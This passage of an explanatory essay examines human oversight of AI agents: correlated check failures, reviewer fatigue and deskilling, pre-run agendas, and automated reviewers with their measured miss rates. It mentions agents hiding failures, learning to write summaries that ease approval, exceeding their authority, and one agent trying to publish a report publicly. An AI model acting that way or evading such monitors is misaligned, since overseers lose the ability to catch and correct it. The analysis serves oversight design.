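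Some of the more favourable results are probably overstated. Zou and colleagues point out that many studies replace the person with a language model, which knows far more than an average user. Real users also struggle to say what they want and make mistakes when they try, which simulated users rarely do. Nobody knows how large the resulting gap in performance is.

Agents act on only some of the feedback people give them. In experiments by Yen and colleagues, only 44% of revisions dealt with all of it. This matters more for critique and teaching than for refusing a command. The harness enforces a supervisor's refusal whether or not the model has understood the reason, but the model itself has to turn critique or teaching into different behaviour. A model in training may also learn what its grader rewards instead of what the reviewer meant.

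The company could make some critiques as binding as a refusal by turning them into tests. After the mistake with the Kellers, it could add an automated test that rejects any merge of two records with different dates of birth, so the agent could not finish until it had separated them. But somebody first has to write the critique as a rule, which is difficult for a comment such as "this letter sounds cold".

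### When the checks fail together

Several weak checks can combine into a strong one. If four checks each catch half of all faults and fail independently, the chance that a fault gets past all four is $0.5^4=0.0625$, or about 6%.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain why the condition about unrelated failures matters so much. They discuss techniques for making AI systems safe, such as training on human feedback, but the same arithmetic applies here. If ten protections each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together only once in ten billion cases. If their failures always coincide, all ten fail together 10% of the time.

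A company that gives all four checks to one reviewer is somewhere between these extremes. Suppose the reviewer is alert half the time, catching 90% of faults, and tired the other half, catching 10%. Each check still catches half of all faults on average. But if the reviewer is tired for the whole of a run, all four checks are poor, and the share of faults that gets through is

$$0.5\times0.1^4+0.5\times0.9^4\approx0.33.$$

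The four checks now miss about 33% of faults instead of 6%, and nearly all of the misses happen when the reviewer is tired. The next table compares other ways of arranging the checks, assuming that reviewers get tired independently of each other.

| Arrangement | Faults missed |
|---|---|
| One reviewer does four checks | 33% |
| The same reviewer does a fifth check | 30% |
| One reviewer does four checks, and software adds an independent one that catches only 20% | 26% |
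| Two reviewers do two checks each | 17% |
| Four reviewers do one check each | 6% |

The software in the third row is much worse on average than the reviewer at finding faults, but adding it helps more than having the same reviewer look a fifth time. Dung and Mai similarly recommend that researchers often favour a technique with different weaknesses over a more dependable one that fails under the same conditions as the other techniques.

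Four reviewers can still share a weakness. If the company never told any of them that a mother and daughter are separate customers, all four will approve the merge, however alert they are. If such faults make up a tenth of the total, at least 10% of all faults will always get through. Zhu and Cai warn that AI reviewers can have the same problem if they see the same misleading information as the agent. People and software may have fewer blind spots in common. In Anthropic's experiment, 110 commands got past both, when about 100 would be expected if their misses were unrelated.

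The checks can also fail together for a reason outside the reviewers. The first such cause Dung and Mai list is unwillingness to pay a "safety tax", the extra cost or loss of performance that safety requires. A company behind schedule might shorten the plan review, turn off approvals and skip inspecting merged records, all in the same week.

A more basic problem with multiplying the checks is that the calculation assumes each of the four could have caught the fault. The case for several checkpoints requires different faults to appear at different stages, and the more this is so, the more faults have only one chance of being caught. The plan's reviewer, for example, cannot see a command that the agent has yet to write, so a careful plan review does not make up for careless approval of that command.

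### Whether attention can keep up

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes command-by-command review as a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run at once. If each agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a supervisor can properly examine a total of 100 actions a day, the supervisor can review a tenth of the actions when there is one agent and a thousandth when there are 100.

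The supervisor could limit review to irreversible actions. Anthropic found that these made up 0.8% of actions by its customers' agents. At that rate, one agent produces 8 a day, which is easily manageable, but 100 agents produce 800, eight times as many as the supervisor can examine.

Better agents should need less checking per action. If an agent takes ten times as many actions and makes one-tenth as many mistakes per action, the total number of mistakes stays the same. But the supervisor has to find them among ten times as much harmless activity, which makes them easier to miss.

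Researchers seldom measure how much time and effort supervisors put into feedback, and Zou and colleagues found no standard way to measure it. A study can therefore report that human help made an agent more accurate without showing that the help saved work or that anyone could keep it up for a whole day.

### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

The calculations so far treat the supervisor's skill as fixed, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent reduces that skill.

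Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who hand a task to a machine spend less time looking for evidence and questioning results, and so gradually lose some of the skill they need to judge the machine's work. Beginners may never acquire it. They cite research on people who use AI in their own work, including early evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker brain connectivity. They also cite a study in which experienced developers supervising coding agents treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. As Bainbridge argued about factory operators, the people in charge of a machine may be least prepared when they most need to step in.

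Developers commonly train and evaluate AI systems on people's reactions, including approvals. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward agents for writing smoothly.

An invented example shows how this could happen. An alert reviewer approves 80% of sound work and 10% of faulty work, a difference of 70 points. A tired reviewer approves 85% of sound work and 80% of faulty work, a difference of 5 points. Suppose a confident, easily skimmed summary adds 10 points to any of these rates. Sound work then raises the alert reviewer's approval rate seven times as much as such a summary does, but the summary raises the tired reviewer's rate twice as much as sound work does. An agent trained on the tired reviewer's approvals would learn, even if its developers didn't intend it, to write summaries that give the next reviewer even less reason to look closely.

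Researchers have observed parts of this process, finding that people get tired of approving things and often prefer AI systems that flatter them, and that agents sometimes hide their failures. But two steps in the argument are still conjectures.

One claim is that supervising agents for months makes people worse at catching faults. Much of the evidence comes from people who used AI for their own tasks, and the study of developers describes their habits but doesn't show that they used to be more careful. The claim also combines tiredness with a loss of skill, and a break can cure only the tiredness. A direct test would follow people who supervise agents and people who do the same work by hand for perhaps a year, then give both groups the same planted faults to find.

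The other conjecture is that careless approvals make agents easier to approve. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop. They give no example of a released agent that changed this way.

Some of the remedies are for the agent's developers to carry out, and others are for the organisation that uses it. Developers can make people think before they see the agent's answer. If the migration tool asked the supervisor to write down how many deletions to expect before it displayed the result, 40,000 would look wrong at once. Developers can also group related changes so that people review them together, and use software to check whatever needs no judgement.

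The organisation can provide breaks, rotate people between tasks and have staff regularly do some of the work without AI. It can also stop rewarding reviewers for how much they approve. To check whether reviewers are still paying attention, it can plant faults and look for reviews getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure becomes less informative once people start trying to score well on it.

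If such measures kept a reviewer alert three-quarters of the time instead of half, the earlier calculation suggests the reviewer would miss 16% of faults instead of 33%, about the same improvement as sharing the checks with a second reviewer. But the paper tests none of its remedies, and Mitchell and colleagues mention early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI.

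Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people might adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent requests authority to act in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be harder, but they don't show that people will fail to adapt.

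They partly agree that better explanations and logs would solve the problem. But they argue that an explanation helps only a person who is still able and willing to question it, and that no display can make up for a shift that is too long.

The most ambitious objection to human oversight is that well-aligned agents will not need it. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated alignment that good, and that training on human preferences cannot produce it if the people involved have stopped looking closely. The second point is convincing where approvals supply the training signal. It is less convincing where developers train an agent on tests that software can check or on written principles, because a user's inattention affects neither.

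### Specifying before and inspecting afterwards

If people are poor at watching an agent while it runs, they could focus on overseeing it before and after the run. Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. The agenda sets out the purposes of the task, the limits of the agent's authority, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand control back.

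An agenda for the customer migration could be short. The purpose is one record per person, and the agent must verify a backup before it deletes anything. When in doubt, it should keep both records, because staff can merge two records later more easily than they can separate a merged one. It should stop and ask if deletions reach 1,000.

After the run, the person compares what the agent did with the agenda and revises the agenda. This comparison can reveal things that approving each action would not. The research leader would probably have approved each refusal, since each had a good reason. But if she saw the week's refusals sorted by sender, she would see how many of the declined requests came from students, and could then add a line about supervision to the agenda.

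The students would still have lost a week, however, and no revision can restore a deleted table. Baum and colleagues accept that people must sometimes intervene during a run, and see their proposal as an addition to such oversight. The handover conditions determine when people intervene, but somebody has to foresee the kind of trouble a condition covers, and the condition has to take effect in time. As Zhu and Cai note, if an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the person has been notified but has no control.

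Inspection afterwards also depends on people finding faults, although they have more time for it. In the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants who reviewed finished tasks caught only about half of the wrong answers. Baum and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which agendas and inspection records satisfy a regulator while nobody reads what the agent did. They think their framework makes such neglect easier to identify, but they don't claim to prevent it.

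Under Baum and colleagues' approach, people still decide what matters, answer the agent when it hands control back, and look for patterns in what it has done. They also remain responsible. If the research leader wrote a poor agenda or never inspected the results, she is at fault. If the agent's software could not follow a good agenda, its provider is responsible. Even when nobody is at fault, Baum and colleagues hold that the research leader owes the students an explanation. They also conclude that nobody should deploy a high-risk agent until it meets their conditions, such as keeping records that a person can check against the agenda.

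### Handing routine checks to software

Anthropic would give most of the routine checks to an automated reviewer, which does not get tired. Anthropic says Claude Code now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. When one agent at the company failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public website, the reviewer stopped it. The reviewer also blocked another agent's deletions, which would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

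Apollo Research, an outside tester, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic used the successful ones to strengthen the reviewer. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the share of missed attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

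BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much less favourable result in its second-hand summary of a stress test with 128 scenarios. The test varied factors including the risk and whether a request covered one object or everything mentioned in a support ticket. Auto mode let through 115 (81%) of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 22 of the 111 that did not. The agent ran on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

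Miss rates of 7% and 81% can both be accurate because the tests required different kinds of judgement. An attack that sends passwords to a stranger looks bad to anyone who reads the command. But a reader can't tell from the command whether an agent may restart every server in a ticket or only one, because that depends on what somebody authorised.

Zhu and Cai would therefore record an agent's authority outside the conversation, in a form that software can enforce. The record would state which systems the agent may touch, which operations it may perform, how much it may spend and when its permission expires. Anthropic's reviewer is already designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. To do that, the user has to leave the automated mode or run the command personally.

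In the customer migration, software and people could divide the checks as follows.

| Question | Work for software | Work for people |
|---|---|---|
| Has the agent deleted too many records? | Count deletions and pause at the limit | Set the limit and decide whether to resume |
| May the agent run this command? | Compare it with the written permissions | Write the permissions and settle unclear cases |
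| Do these two records belong to one customer? | List merged pairs with different names or birth dates | Define "customer" and judge the doubtful pairs |
| Should a correction apply to later migrations? | Try it on earlier cases | Decide how broadly it applies |
| Does the automated reviewer still work? | Run planted faults and log the results | Choose realistic faults and inspect some approvals by hand |

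Under this division, people would get fewer requests, and a larger share would need their judgement. That should reduce approval fatigue. But people would also stop seeing the ordinary commands from which they learn what a normal migration looks like, which could make them worse at judging the unusual ones. Doing an occasional migration by hand, as Mitchell and colleagues' remedies suggest, would keep staff in practice but take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.
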